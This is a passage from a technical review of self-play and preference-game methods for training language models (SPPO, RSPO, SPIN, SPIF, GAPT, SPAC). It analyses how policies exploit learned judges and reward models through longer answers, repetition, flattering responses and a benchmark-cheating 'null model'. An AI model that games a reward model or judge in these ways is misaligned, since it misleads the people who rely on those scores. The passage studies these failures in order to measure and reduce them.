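The length-controlled win rate peaked in the third round, while the raw win rate kept rising until the sixth and the answers almost doubled in length. This is roughly the pattern we would expect if the policy were exploiting a judge that favours long answers, and Tang and colleagues offer over-optimisation as a hypothesis for the decline in the length-controlled rate. To confirm it, they would need to show that PairRM's own judgements of the policy kept improving while the outside scores fell, but the table of results by round does not include PairRM's judgements. Overfitting to the prompts could also have contributed. Tang and colleagues divided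 about 60,000 prompts into three parts and used one part per round, so from the fourth round, when the decline began, training must have reused prompts the policy had already seen.

Their own method, Regularized Self-Play Policy Optimization (RSPO), adds a penalty to the SPPO loss:

SPPO loss + λ · R(π, π₀)

R can be any of several measures of distance from the reference policy, and λ sets its weight. If R meets a convexity condition and the updates are exact, the last policy converges to the equilibrium of the penalised game. The best version for Mistral-7B combined two KL divergences. After three rounds it had a length-controlled win rate of 35.4%, compared with 28.5% for the published SPPO model and 29.2% for the best of the nine repeated SPPO rounds. Its answers averaged 2,286 characters, compared with 2,163 for the published model. With Llama-3-8B, the win rate rose from 38.8% to 43.7%,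 but answers were about a fifth longer. With Gemma-2-2B, the win rate rose by 1.3 points.

Reverse KL, the penalty used in the standard pipeline, averages over the policy's responses. Forward KL averages over the reference policy's responses and is large when the policy rarely produces something the reference often writes. On Mistral-7B, a stronger forward penalty made answers shorter but lowered the raw win rate. Reverse KL improved the win rate, but answers grew longer as the penalty grew stronger. This increase in length is odd, because the reference model's answers averaged only 1,676 characters, and a stronger pull towards them should shorten the policy's answers. On Llama-3-8B, forward KL hardly affected length and did worse than no penalty, while reverse KL alone did best.

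Tang and colleagues also measured diversity with Self-BLEU, which rises as a model's answers to the same prompt overlap more. Over three rounds, SPPO's score rose slightly, from 0.751 to 0.758. With a reverse KL penalty it fell from 0.747 to 0.691, and with the combined penalty it ended at 0.714. Reverse KL is usually thought to narrow a model's output, but the researchers suggest that the reference policy already gave several kinds of good answer and that the penalty preserved them. A policy that relies on one way of exploiting the judge should become more repetitive, so the lower scores with the penalties are mildly encouraging.

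It is still doubtful that the penalty worked by reducing exploitation. If it had only stopped the policy from exploiting PairRM's errors, the penalised policy should have done worse under PairRM and better elsewhere. Instead, PairRM preferred the RSPO model to the SPPO model 57% of the time, so the penalty also seems to have made training more effective at optimising for PairRM's preferences. Another outside judge, the reward model ArmoRM, gave the two models overall scores of 0.719 and 0.716, with the RSPO model slightly higher for truthfulness and slightly lower for honesty. These nearly equal scores make the seven-point difference on AlpacaEval much less impressive.

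*RSPO* includes a small numerical example in which the penalty prevents over-optimisation. The learned payoffs differ from the true ones, and the true equilibrium lies between the reference point and the equilibrium of the learned game. Training towards the learned equilibrium therefore passes near the true one, where a well-chosen penalty stops it. In the example with H, by contrast, the best policy gives H less often than the reference policy does, so every step away from the reference is harmful. Real judges probably create both situations at once, because they correctly reward clearer answers but also wrongly reward flattering ones.

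### Confident verdicts on near-identical responses

When two responses mean almost the same thing, a good judge should give each about a 50% chance of winning. *S-SPPO* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that PairRM often gave one response a much higher chance, even when a separate model scored the pair's similarity above 0.9. This matters for SPPO because the method treats win rates as exact targets, so a lopsided win rate for two equivalent responses makes the policy raise the probability of one and lower the other's for no good reason.

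Their correction shrinks each win rate towards one half:

corrected win rate = ½ + (1 − S) · (win rate − ½)

S is the similarity, from 0 to 1. If PairRM gives a response a 95% win rate and S is 0.9, the target falls to 54.5%. A second change penalises the policy for giving the two responses nearly identical internal representations. This is meant to stop the correction from making the policy worse at telling them apart. The corrected win rates of two responses still add up to 1, so this is still a preference game.

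Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B for three rounds with PairRM as the judge. Plain SPPO's scores fell from 8.01 to 7.93 on MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of 10, and from 31.0% to 29.8% on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts. The corrected method's scores rose from 8.03 to 8.22 and from 30.0% to 31.5%. On AlpacaEval, plain SPPO improved every round and finished with a length-controlled win rate of 44.8%. The corrected method reached 47.5%, compared with 46.2% for the similarity correction alone and 45.2% for the internal penalty alone.

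The declines are small enough to be noise. In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) used other game methods to train the same Llama model three times at each of several settings. Arena-Hard scores had a standard deviation of 1.9 to 5.4 points between runs at the same setting, so a fall of 1.2 points is weak evidence of a real decline. On Mistral-7B, plain SPPO's Arena-Hard score rose in every round.

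The correction adds information that the judge lacks, which changing the game's algorithm cannot do. But it only covers errors between similar responses, and it cannot distinguish those errors from real differences. For example, it also weakens the comparison between two medical answers that differ only in one digit of the dose, because their wording is nearly identical. Shrinking a win rate towards 50% also never changes which response is ahead, so if H resembles every honest response to the same degree, it remains the equilibrium of the game without a penalty.

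### Playing against a range of possible judges

Ahmed and colleagues start from the possibility that the estimated preferences are wrong. An equilibrium can depend on a margin so slim that a few more labels would reverse it, a problem they call "fragile consensus". In their game, the policy faces an opponent that picks both the rival responses and the preferences used to judge them. The opponent can choose any preferences within a set distance ρ of the estimate. For a single pair with an estimated win rate p₀, changing it to p uses up

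p · log(p/p₀) + (1 − p) · log[(1 − p)/(1 − p₀)]

of that distance, and the costs of all pairs have to add up to no more than ρ. If the true preferences lie within the range, the policy's worst result in this game is a lower limit on its real win rate, apart from the effect of the KL penalty.

The flattering response, H, shows the benefit and limits of this approach when there is only one honest response and no KL penalty. Lowering the judge's 60% preference for H to a tie requires a ρ of at least 0.020, so at any smaller ρ the policy still gives H every time. Lowering it to the true figure of 20% requires a ρ of at least 0.335. Because ρ limits the size of the judge's error but not its direction, the opponent can then also raise the win rate to about 95%. The policy's best defence against both possibilities is to give H about 60% of the time. Under true preference, it then wins 32% of comparisons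 with the honest response, up from 20%. The guarantee holds, but the policy still flatters most of the time.

The exact problem is too hard to solve, so Ahmed and colleagues solve an approximation with four players: the policy, its rival, the adverse preferences, and a multiplier that enforces the limit. They first tested the method on 60 small games with three responses each, where one of the three comparisons had a margin of only 1.5 to 4 percentage points. When ρ was 0.2 in both training and testing, the robust policy's worst case was better than the ordinary equilibrium's in all 60 games, by about 0.03 on average. But policies trained with ρ = 0.4 were too cautious when the preferences could shift by only 0.05, and did worse than the ordinary equilibrium in every game.

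A further experiment used Reddit summaries, with PairRM supplying the estimated preferences during training. Three language models not used in training then compared the robust policy's summaries with those of a policy trained by Nash-MD, on 1,000 prompts at each of two values of ρ. The robust policy won between 57.7% and 73.2% of the time in five of the six comparisons and 49.2% in the other. Testing with several judges from different developers is much better than reusing the training judge. But the experiment compares two games, so it cannot show whether either has an advantage over a reward model. Ahmed and colleagues also state that their experiments do not verify any of the theoretical guarantees.

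### Exploring where the judge is least certain

In self-play, the policy learns only about responses that it or its opponent writes. Nan and colleagues prove that this can make learning extremely slow. They construct a game in which the policy almost never writes the responses that would reveal its weakness. In this game, the standard method, INPO, stays a fixed distance from equilibrium until the number of samples is exponential in the inverse of the KL coefficient. For a coefficient of 0.01, their bound gives at least a 90% chance that INPO makes no real progress in the first 1.8 billion samples.

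Their remedy, Exploratory Nash Preference Optimization, trains an additional policy to look for responses on which the current policy and some plausible alternative still disagree, given the comparisons so far. Another term in the loss keeps the main policy close to its own recent samples. With both, the exponential dependence disappears. The practical version, called DENPO, replaces the search with a cheaper approximation. In the main experiment, every method had the same prompts and the same reward model as judge, and the researchers repeated each run three times:

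| Method, after three rounds | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model (Llama-3-8B-Instruct) | 28.6% | 36.4% |
| XPO, an exploration method that is not a game | 40.8% ± 0.6 | 45.3% ± 2.6 |
| INPO, default settings | 45.8% ± 0.5 | 50.8% ± 1.9 |
| INPO, most aggressive settings | 26.8% ± 1.6 | 17.7% ± 5.4 |
| DENPO, most aggressive settings | 47.9% ± 1.5 | 55.1% ± 2.2 |

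The aggressive settings used eight times the default step size and a quarter of the default KL coefficient. Under these settings, INPO scored below the starting model on all four of the study's measures in every run. Training with a preference game can therefore still make a model worse. These scores come only from the outside judges, so it is unclear whether INPO was exploiting the reward model or just failing to train properly.

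INPO's lead over XPO at the default settings is some of the better evidence that a game can help. Cyclic preferences can't explain much of that lead, though, because the judge was a reward model, whose scores put all responses in a single order. The methods also sampled differently, with XPO taking half of its responses from the starting model and INPO taking all of them from the current policy.

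Exploration makes the quality of the judge more important. The proofs assume that each comparison reflects true preference, but with a learned judge, a rare response that wins could just as easily be an exploit as a real improvement. Ordinary self-play is slow to find rare responses, including both good ones and bad ones that the judge wrongly prefers. Deliberate exploration makes both easier to find.

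### What a higher win rate can prove

Most of this evidence is win rates judged by language models. Tsai and colleagues' independent study of Direct Nash Optimization, published in November 2026 from runs made in 2024, shows how hard such results are to interpret. Three rounds raised the length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o from 31.7% to 45.3% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 6.8% to 18.4% for Mistral-7B. The trained Llama model scored higher than Llama-3.1-70B, which has nearly nine times as many parameters.

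GPT-4o wrote the teacher's responses, rated all the candidates in training, served as the opponent in the test, and judged the winner. Its own response was preferred in 23% to 67% of the training pairs, depending on the round. The policy might have become better at answering, or more like GPT-4o in ways that GPT-4o rewards. When Tsai and colleagues removed the teacher's responses in a separate set of runs, the length-controlled win rate dropped from 43.9% to 37.0%, while the raw win rate hardly changed. When Llama-3.1-70B replaced GPT-4o for the ratings, the main run kept 62% of its gain. Neither result shows which happened, because a better teacher would also produce a larger gain and GPT-4o was still the final judge.

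Answers also grew longer, from 2,237 to 3,786 characters for Llama and from 1,375 to 7,506 for Mistral. AlpacaEval's length control is a statistical adjustment, and nobody has checked it for answers as long as Mistral's. The models' ranking also depended on the opponent. Against an older version of GPT-4, a model trained once with DPO on a fixed dataset had a higher length-controlled win rate than the models from the first two rounds of the game, although it had done worse than both against GPT-4o. Each configuration was trained only once, and Tsai and colleagues treat differences of a few points as suggestive at most.

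Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, tried to measure how much a judge favours models trained on its own writing. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained a copy of a smaller model on each set of answers. The same three models then judged the copies against one another. To get the leakage score for two judges, they took a copy's win rate under the judge whose answers it was trained on, subtracted its average win rate under both judges, and divided the result by that average. If each judge prefers the copy trained on its own answers 62% of the time, each copy's average win rate is 50% and the score is 24%.

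For Mistral-7B copies taught by GPT-4o and Gemini, the score averaged 23.6% over two benchmarks. Tsai and colleagues cite this figure as "about 24%" to warn about their own results. It can't be subtracted from their win rates because it is a relative measure from a different kind of training. The score also varies widely. It was −0.1% for copies taught by GPT-4o and Llama, and 1.7% with a larger student model. A score near zero could mean that neither judge is biased or that both have the same bias, so replacing GPT-4o with Llama as the evaluator might not remove the problem.

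The most extreme warning comes from *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), which describes a "null model" that gives the same irrelevant response to every prompt. The researchers designed this response to mislead the judge, without using the benchmark's prompts. It achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a score of 83.0 on Arena-Hard and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench. Most of the results for RSPO, S-SPPO and DENPO come from these benchmarks, and none of those methods scored as high. This does not mean that the trained policies cheat in the same way, because self-play is unlikely to find such a carefully designed text. But a high win rate under an automatic judge reflects that judge's choices, which can be completely unrelated to quality.

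### What a sound test would need

None of these studies meets all four of the conditions that would let a reader attribute better results to less exploitation:

| Study | Judge from outside training | Non-game method with the same training judge | Comparison at equal KL | Human judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Yes | Yes, iterative DPO | No | No |
| Chen and colleagues | Yes | Yes, iterative DPO | No | No |
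| Ahmed and colleagues | Yes, three models | No | No | No |
| Nan and colleagues | Yes | Yes, XPO | No | No |
| Tsai and colleagues | No | Partly, with other data | No | No |

Exploitation is a gap between the training judge's verdict and an independent one, so measuring it requires an outside judge. Researchers should report both verdicts after every round, because a falling outside score alone could come from overfitting or unstable training. The outside judge should come from a different source than the training judge and any teacher, or it may share the error the policy is exploiting.

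The non-game baseline should start from the same model and use the same prompts, frozen judge and number of fresh samples. The iterative DPO baseline in *RSPO* comes close. With PairRM as the judge, it peaked at 24.2% in its second round and fell to 22.3% in the third, while SPPO kept improving, to 28.5%, with answers of similar length. That favours SPPO, but the game may not be the reason, because the two methods also learn differently from each comparison. DPO treats the preferred response as the certain winner, whereas SPPO uses the estimated win rate, which a method without a game could also use.

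Comparing policies at equal KL means comparing ones that have moved the same distance from the reference policy, whatever coefficients produced them. In the example with H, the policy trained with a game produced H 2.7% of the time and the one trained with a reward model produced it 37% of the time, both with a coefficient of 0.1. At equal KL the difference vanished. If both methods stop after three rounds, a game that merely trains more slowly will look more resistant to exploitation. The fairest comparison would plot each method's true quality against KL over a wide range, as Gao and colleagues did for reward models. In a version of their design for games, a large preference model could replace human judgement, and a smaller one trained on its labels could serve as the judge.

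Such an experiment would show whether the game reduces errors as judged by the large model, but that model also makes errors, so people would still need to compare a sample of responses without knowing which method produced them. The most informative sample would include pairs on which the training judge is confident and the outside judge disagrees, because exploited errors are most likely there. It would also include randomly selected pairs to estimate how common those errors are.

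## Can human examples take the judge's place?

Every method so far needs a judge to compare responses and inherits that judge's mistakes. Another family of games uses example answers instead. It trains the policy to write responses that a classifier can't tell from the examples, so no model has to decide which of two responses is better.

### Telling the examples from the policy's own answers

The best-known version is SPIN, which Chen, Deng and colleagues proposed in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024). It starts from a model that has already learned to imitate a set of example answers. In each round, the previous policy πₜ writes a response y′ to every prompt in the set. The new policy π then trains on pairs made up of that response and the example answer y, with the loss

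ℓ( λ · log[π(y)/πₜ(y)] − λ · log[π(y′)/πₜ(y′)] ), where ℓ(z) = log(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The loss falls as the new policy makes the human example more likely and the old response less likely, relative to the previous policy πₜ. It has the same form as the DPO loss, but the human example is always the preferred response and πₜ is the reference.

In principle the game has two players. One looks for a score f that is high on human examples and low on responses from the old policy, πₜ. The other looks for a policy that scores well under f, with a KL penalty of strength λ for moving away from πₜ. The best such policy is proportional to πₜ · exp(f/λ), by the same calculation as in the multiplicative-weights update. Solving for f gives λ · log(π/πₜ), up to a constant, so any policy π defines a score. Training one model so that its score separates human examples from the old policy's responses therefore also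 produces the next opponent.

Chen and colleagues show that an exact update gives

πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ πₜ(y) · [p(y)/πₜ(y)]^(1/λ)

where p(y) is the probability of y among the examples. Suppose the people who wrote the examples answered some question correctly 90% of the time and repeated a common mistake 10% of the time. The policy starts at 50% each, and λ is 2.

In the first round, correct answers are more common among the examples than among the policy's responses, so correct answers get a positive score, log(0.9/0.5) = 0.59. The mistake scores log(0.1/0.5) = −1.61. The update multiplies the two probabilities by 1.34 and 0.45. After rescaling, 75% of the policy's answers are correct. In the second round the scores are closer to zero, at 0.18 and −0.92, and the policy reaches 84%. Further rounds bring it closer to 90%, where both scores are zero.

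Training stops once the policy matches the examples, because the classifier can no longer distinguish the two. Every pair of responses is then equally likely to occur in either order. Because the loss function ℓ is convex, any change to the policy that lowers the loss for one order raises it at least as much for the other. No policy can therefore bring the average loss below its current value of log 2.

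The example also shows that the policy learns to make the common mistake 10% of the time, and that nothing in the game lowers that rate further. A policy that already answered correctly 98% of the time would drop to about 95% in the first round. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of examples caps performance.

In practice, the rounds are far from exact. An exact update multiplies the remaining distance to the human examples, measured in log-odds, by 1 − 1/λ. This factor is one half in the worked example, but the researchers set λ to 0.1 in all but the last round, which makes it −9. An exact first round would then overshoot to odds of about 3.5 billion to one in favour of the correct answer, and an exact second round would overshoot even further in the opposite direction. As with SPPO, the policy presumably stays reasonable because training stops long before the loss reaches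 its minimum.

### What SPIN achieved

The SPIN experiments used a 7-billion-parameter model built on Mistral-7B and 50,000 prompts from UltraChat, which the model had already trained on. Over four rounds, the average score on six standard tests rose from 58.1 to 60.8, 62.1, 63.0 and 63.2. Most of the gain came from grade-school mathematics (26.8 to 39.0) and TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions (43.7 to 54.9). Another pass of ordinary imitation on UltraChat instead lowered the average to 57.2. A model trained with DPO on about 62,000 comparisons rated by GPT-4 reached 61.3, so SPIN did better without any new judgements. The starting model dates from 2023, and these scores are now mainly of historical interest.

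The examples came from UltraChat, which consists of dialogues generated with OpenAI's models, although Chen and colleagues describe them as human data. SPIN therefore trained its model to imitate a stronger model, including any behaviors that model had learned from its own reward training.

The sample answers show that imitation can copy the form of an answer without its substance. One prompt asks how economic growth in Horsham, an English town, compares with its neighbours' growth. The example answer says it has no access to the latest data and suggests where to look. After three rounds, the policy also starts by saying it lacks recent data, but then gives growth forecasts to a decimal place and attributes them to a 2019 report by PwC.

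### Imitation as a contest over the reward

*Adversarial imitation learning* is an older method, used in robotics, in which a policy learns from demonstrations while a second player learns a reward that separates the demonstrations from the policy's behaviour. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* shows that SPIN fits this description. In its simplest form, the game is

max over r, min over π of { average r on the examples − average r on π's responses − ψ(r) }

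The reward player r tries to widen the gap between the two averages, and the policy tries to close it. The term ψ(r) restrains the reward player, and its form determines which measure of distance between the policy and the examples the game minimises. SPIN's logistic loss corresponds to the KL divergence.

According to the analysis, SPIN is unstable for two reasons. First, its implicit reward has no upper limit. If a response makes up 1% of the examples but only one in a million of the policy's responses, the ideal score is log 10,000, or 9.2, and it keeps growing as the response gets rarer under the policy. Second, some examples are no better than the policy's own answer, or are worse, but training still treats them as clearly better, so the reward overfits to whatever happens to distinguish them. In a SPIN run, the gradient norm, which measures how steeply the loss changes with the model's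 parameters, started near 10,000 and fell to about 0.0001.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SPACE*, offer another explanation. If the policy's response is identical to the human example, the two terms in SPIN's loss cancel and the pair provides no training signal. In their experiments, SPIN's average score peaked at iteration 2 and then declined, whereas in the original SPIN experiments it was still rising slightly at iteration 3. Their method, SPACE, classifies each response separately as real or generated. For an identical pair, its loss is lowest when the policy leaves that response's probability unchanged, so the pair still discourages drift. But SPIN's terms cancel completely only when the responses are identical. If the responses differ but come from matching distributions, SPIN's average loss still favours the current policy, so the argument explains a weakening training signal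 better than a falling score.

The remedy in the imitation-learning analysis is SPIF, which puts a quadratic penalty on the reward. The ideal reward for a response then becomes

(1/c) · [p(y) − π(y)] / [p(y) + π(y)]

which always lies between −1/c and 1/c. In the experiments c was 2, so the rare response above would score almost 0.5 instead of 9.2. In practice, the policy learns by regression, with a target of 0.5 for the implicit reward of each example and −0.5 for each of its own earlier responses. An additional penalty limits how far it moves in each round.

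The researchers compared the methods on 50,000 UltraChat examples, with five random seeds. The average scores on four multiple-choice tests after three rounds were:

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 63.2 | 63.2 | 72.9 |
| Ordinary imitation | 64.9 | 64.3 | 73.3 |
| SPIN | 64.8 | 64.5 | 73.4 |
| SPACE | 65.7 | 64.8 | 73.6 |
| SPIF | 66.7 | 65.5 | 74.0 |

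SPIN always scored within 0.2 points of ordinary imitation, so self-play alone was not enough to produce a gain. SPIF beat ordinary imitation by 0.7 to 1.8 points. When the researchers continued SPIF on Qwen3-4B for six rounds, scores levelled off after the third, as we would expect if the policy had learned most of what it could from the examples. The convergence proof covers the average of all the policies, but the tests used the last one. Because multiple-choice tests have fixed answers, these results don't show how the policies behave when a judge can be fooled.

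### Adding realism to a task reward

Training a policy only to imitate examples doesn't reward it for exceeding them. One approach is to keep a reward for the task and use the examples to stop the policy from exploiting that reward. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (Wu, Brade and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a model that plays chords to accompany a live melody. The model has to choose each chord before it hears the melody note that the chord will accompany. Its task reward comes mainly from learned models that estimate how well the chords fit the melody, and a policy trained with ordinary reinforcement learning exploits these models by repeating a few safe chords.

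GAPT adds a discriminator, a classifier that estimates the probability D that a chord sequence came from a real song rather than the policy. The policy receives −log(1 − D) on top of the task reward. Repetitive sequences earn little of this bonus because the discriminator can easily recognise them as generated. Realistic chords still lose task reward if they ignore the melody.

If the discriminator learns too quickly, it rejects everything and the policy gets no signal about which changes would help. For the first 200 steps, the researchers therefore updated the discriminator once for every five policy updates. After that, they updated it only when the policy's average bonus over the last three updates exceeded 1, which corresponds to a D of roughly 63%. Over 1,000 policy updates, they updated the discriminator only 67 times.

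The table shows results on melodies from the test set and from a collection not used to train the chord model. Harmony is the share of time the melody note belongs to the chord, and diversity estimates the number of distinct patterns in the output.

| System | Harmony, test set | Diversity, test set | Harmony, new collection | Diversity, new collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.368 | 29.5 | 0.362 | 16.4 |
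| GAPT without the discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 | 0.447 | 8.0 |
| GAPT | 0.497 | 26.6 | 0.470 | 11.3 |
| Real songs | 0.727 | 27.9 | 0.784 | 11.0 |

The discriminator restored most of the lost diversity without reducing harmony. Across three training runs, diversity on the test set rose by much more than it varied between runs, while harmony rose by about as much as it varied. Diversity also recovered under another reinforcement-learning algorithm, rising from 16.9 to 26.6. Every version already had a KL penalty, which Wu and colleagues consider insufficient in this setting. But its coefficient was only 0.001, so a stronger penalty might have preserved more diversity.

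Twelve experienced musicians then played with three anonymous systems: GAPT, the imitation-only model, and ReaLchords, an earlier model trained by reinforcement learning. GAPT had the highest average rating on all three questions, and it scored significantly higher than ReaLchords on how quickly it adapted and how much control the musicians felt they had. One musician complained that ReaLchords kept giving "the same two chords". These ratings are valuable evidence because the musicians judged the systems while using them. But ReaLchords also had less training data and no bonus for varied output, and the musicians did not play with the version of GAPT that lacked only the discriminator. The study is therefore stronger evidence for GAPT as a whole than for its discriminator.

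### How far the music result carries over to text

In music, variety is part of what players want, and a discriminator can detect repetition from the chords alone. This one was not given the melody. Adding the melody to its input lowered diversity to 23.5 and harmony to 0.467, possibly because the discriminator began to memorise the training pairs. In text, some forms of exploitation are just as easy to detect, such as padding, repeated phrases and excessive length. A false statement in fluent prose is much harder to detect because it can look exactly like a true one. Answers to a factual question may also become more varied only because the mistakes do.

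Ye and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test in text, in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*. They trained a discriminator to score GPT-5-Chat's answers above those of a smaller model, and trained the smaller model to raise its own score. The examples again came from a language model, not people. When the researchers trained the discriminator first and then froze it, the smaller model was exploiting it after about 300 steps, with answers of up to 1,300 tokens that no longer resembled GPT-5-Chat's. Training remained stable for thousands of steps, with no sign of exploitation, when the discriminator kept learning alongside the smaller model.

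A frozen discriminator may have learned that longer answers tend to come from the teacher, and the policy can exploit this by writing answers far longer than any the teacher writes. If the discriminator keeps training, it is given those overlong answers labelled as the policy's and can learn to score them lower. In human evaluations, the resulting models won more than 50% of the time and lost less than 30% in almost all comparisons with the starting models and with models trained by ordinary imitation. However, the researchers chose which saved version of each model to report partly by whether its answers had an acceptable length. This would have screened out the most obvious exploitation in the final results, so the main evidence of stability is the comparison over the course of training.

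*Escaping the Verifier* (2025) extends the idea to reasoning. Its policy and critic both reason before they answer, and the critic learns to tell the policy's answers from an expert's. A critic that works through a problem could detect a wrong step that a quick classifier would miss, so answers that pass as an expert's would more often be correct. But the critic could also rely on an easier clue, such as the expert's style.

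### Can a policy exploit a discriminator?

A policy can exploit a frozen discriminator. Continuing to train the discriminator helps but causes other problems. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* that a discriminator trained only on the policy's latest responses can forget how to recognise earlier failures. If the policy switches from inventing facts to refusing unhelpfully, the invented facts disappear from the training data, and the policy can return to them. In their experiments, the discriminator's accuracy on fresh responses fell below 50% six times, meaning it scored the policy's answers above the teacher's more often than not. Filling half of each training batch with older comparisons reduced the number of dips to one and raised scores by 1 to 2 percentage points on average.

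The music experiment failed more directly. When Wu and colleagues removed the hand-written penalties for breaking basic rules, the policy earned reward with chord sequences that weren't even in a valid format, although the discriminator was still running and had been trained with only valid sequences labelled as real. One possible reason is that −log(1 − D) never drops below zero, so a sequence that the discriminator is certain is fake gets no bonus rather than a penalty, and a high enough task reward can make up for that. Doubling the weight of the discriminator's reward didn't help either, as harmony fell from 0.497 to 0.456.

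Even a perfect discriminator would not measure quality. Ma and colleagues prove that the ideal score, for a discriminator trained on pairs, is

log[p(y)/π(y)] + a constant for each prompt

where p is again the distribution of the examples. A response scores well if it is more common among the examples than among the policy's responses, whether it is good or bad. An excellent answer that no example resembles gets a very low score.

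Averaged over the policy's own responses, this score is the negative of the KL divergence from the policy to the examples, apart from the constant. Adding it to a task reward with weight w therefore has the same effect as the KL penalty in the standard pipeline, with the examples taking the place of the reference policy. At equilibrium,

π(y) ∝ p(y) · exp(r(y)/w)

The flattering response H shows what this means for exploitation. With a KL coefficient of 0.1, ordinary RLHF raised H from 1% of responses to 37%. Replace that penalty with a perfect discriminator of weight 0.1:

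| Share of H among the examples | Share of H in the trained policy |
|---|---|
| 1% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 5.5% |
| 0% | 0% |

If H is as common in the examples as in the reference policy's output, the discriminator gives no additional protection. The discriminator helps when the examples contain fewer exploits than that output, which is plausible for carefully written human answers but less so for answers copied from another model that has been through reward training. Ruling out H completely would also require a perfect discriminator. One trained on a finite set of examples can't reliably distinguish responses people would never write from those that are missing by chance.

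## Can an adversary make the reward harder to exploit?

A discriminator works alongside the reward model but does not correct its errors. Other methods set an adversary against the reward itself. In some, the adversary picks the reward function least favourable to the policy from those that fit the human comparisons. In others, it writes responses that the reward model scores too highly, and developers use these responses to retrain the reward model or train a detector.

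### Planning for the worst reward that fits

Comparisons never settle every score. Suppose two reward functions explain the data equally well. They agree about an honest response but not about a suspect response, which is unlike anything people compared:

| | Suspect response | Honest response |
|---|---|---|
| First reward function | 3 | 1 |
| Second reward function | −1 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |
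| Worst case | −1 | 1 |

Ordinary training produces a single reward function, which could be either of these. If it is the first, the policy learns to write the suspect response. A pessimistic method instead evaluates each policy by its lowest score under any function that fits. A policy that gives the suspect response a fraction s of the time scores 1 + 2s under the first function and 1 − 2s under the second, so its lowest score is 1 − 2s, which is greatest when s is zero.

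The pessimistic policy avoids the suspect response only because the functions disagree about it. If the second function scored it 2 instead of −1, its worst score would be 2, and the policy would write it every time. Every function that fits the preference data may overrate the same response, either because the labellers preferred it or because the functions all extrapolate in the same way.

The simplest way to approximate the set of fitting functions is to use an ensemble of a few reward models trained with different random seeds or on different parts of the data. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes three ways to combine their scores: the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. In the table, the mean gives a tie, while the other two rules favour the honest response. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization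 without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies the minimum to DPO, where each model in the ensemble defines a score through its own probabilities. Ensembles have the weakness just described, because they still reward a misleading feature when all their members agree on it, as Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

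### A critic that keeps lowering the score

Ji, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play with Adversarial Critic*, turn pessimism into a game that needs no ensemble. Their method, SPAC, pairs the policy π with a critic f, a reward function that changes during training. The policy maximises L(f, π), and the critic replies by minimising

L(f, π) + λ · E(f)

L(f, π) is the average score of the policy's responses minus the average score of the reference policy's responses. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt does not change how well f fits the comparisons, so without the subtraction the critic could lower L by lowering all scores together, which would give no information about the policy. E(f) is the average of −log P(preferred response beats rejected response) under the Bradley–Terry model, so it is higher when f fits the comparisons less well. The coefficient λ sets how heavily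 the critic is penalized for contradicting the data.

Each round of the theoretical algorithm has two steps. The critic first finds its best reply to the current policy. The policy then makes a multiplicative-weights update, with f in place of the win rate and a step size of 1/η. The practical version drops the separate critic through the same substitution as SPIN, writing the critic's score as η · log(π/πₜ). One language model then minimises the average of

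η · { log[π(y)/πₜ(y)] − log[π(y′)/πₜ(y′)] } − λ · log σ( η · log[π(y⁺)/πₜ(y⁺)] − η · log[π(y⁻)/πₜ(y⁻)] )

Here y is a fresh response from the current policy, y′ is a response from the dataset, and y⁺ and y⁻ are the preferred and rejected responses in a comparison. The first term makes the policy's own responses less likely relative to those in the data, and the second is the DPO loss. One round of SPAC is DPO when λ is very large, and SPAC becomes SPIN when λ is zero.

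Ji and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the final policy's true reward falls short of the best policy's by at most a quantity of the order of

(Cκ + R) · √(log|Π| / n) + R · √(D/T)

n is the number of comparisons, T the number of rounds, R a limit on the size of the scores and κ a constant that grows with R. |Π| is the number of policies under consideration, and D is the KL divergence of the best policy from the initial one. As with SPO and SPPO, the guarantee covers a random choice among the policies from all rounds, not the last iterate. It also assumes that some function available to the critic is the true reward.

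The data-coverage assumption is that C is finite. C measures how much larger a reward function's error can be when one response in a pair comes from the best policy than when both come from the reference policy. This is a fairly weak condition because the data only has to cover what the best policy would write, not what every policy might. But C can be large if the best policy favours responses that the reference policy rarely writes. For example, if the best policy always gives a response that the reference policy writes one time in a thousand, C could reach about 22, and offsetting that would take about 500 times as many comparisons as when C is 1.

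The flattering response H shows how the critic behaves when the labels themselves are wrong. Suppose every comparison sets H against an honest response, H wins 60% of them, and the reference policy gives H 1% of the time. If the policy gives H a fraction h of the time, the critic's best choice for H's lead in score, Δ, satisfies

σ(Δ) = 0.6 − (h − 0.01)/λ

The critic rewards flattery less as the policy flatters more often. The policy shifts towards H while Δ is positive, so training settles where Δ is zero, at h = 0.01 + 0.1λ. The policy gives H 11% of the time at λ = 1, 51% at λ = 5, and always from λ = 9.9 upwards. The theory requires λ to grow in proportion to √n, so with enough data the policy flatters every time. The guarantee still holds, because the "true" reward in it is whatever reward explains the labels.

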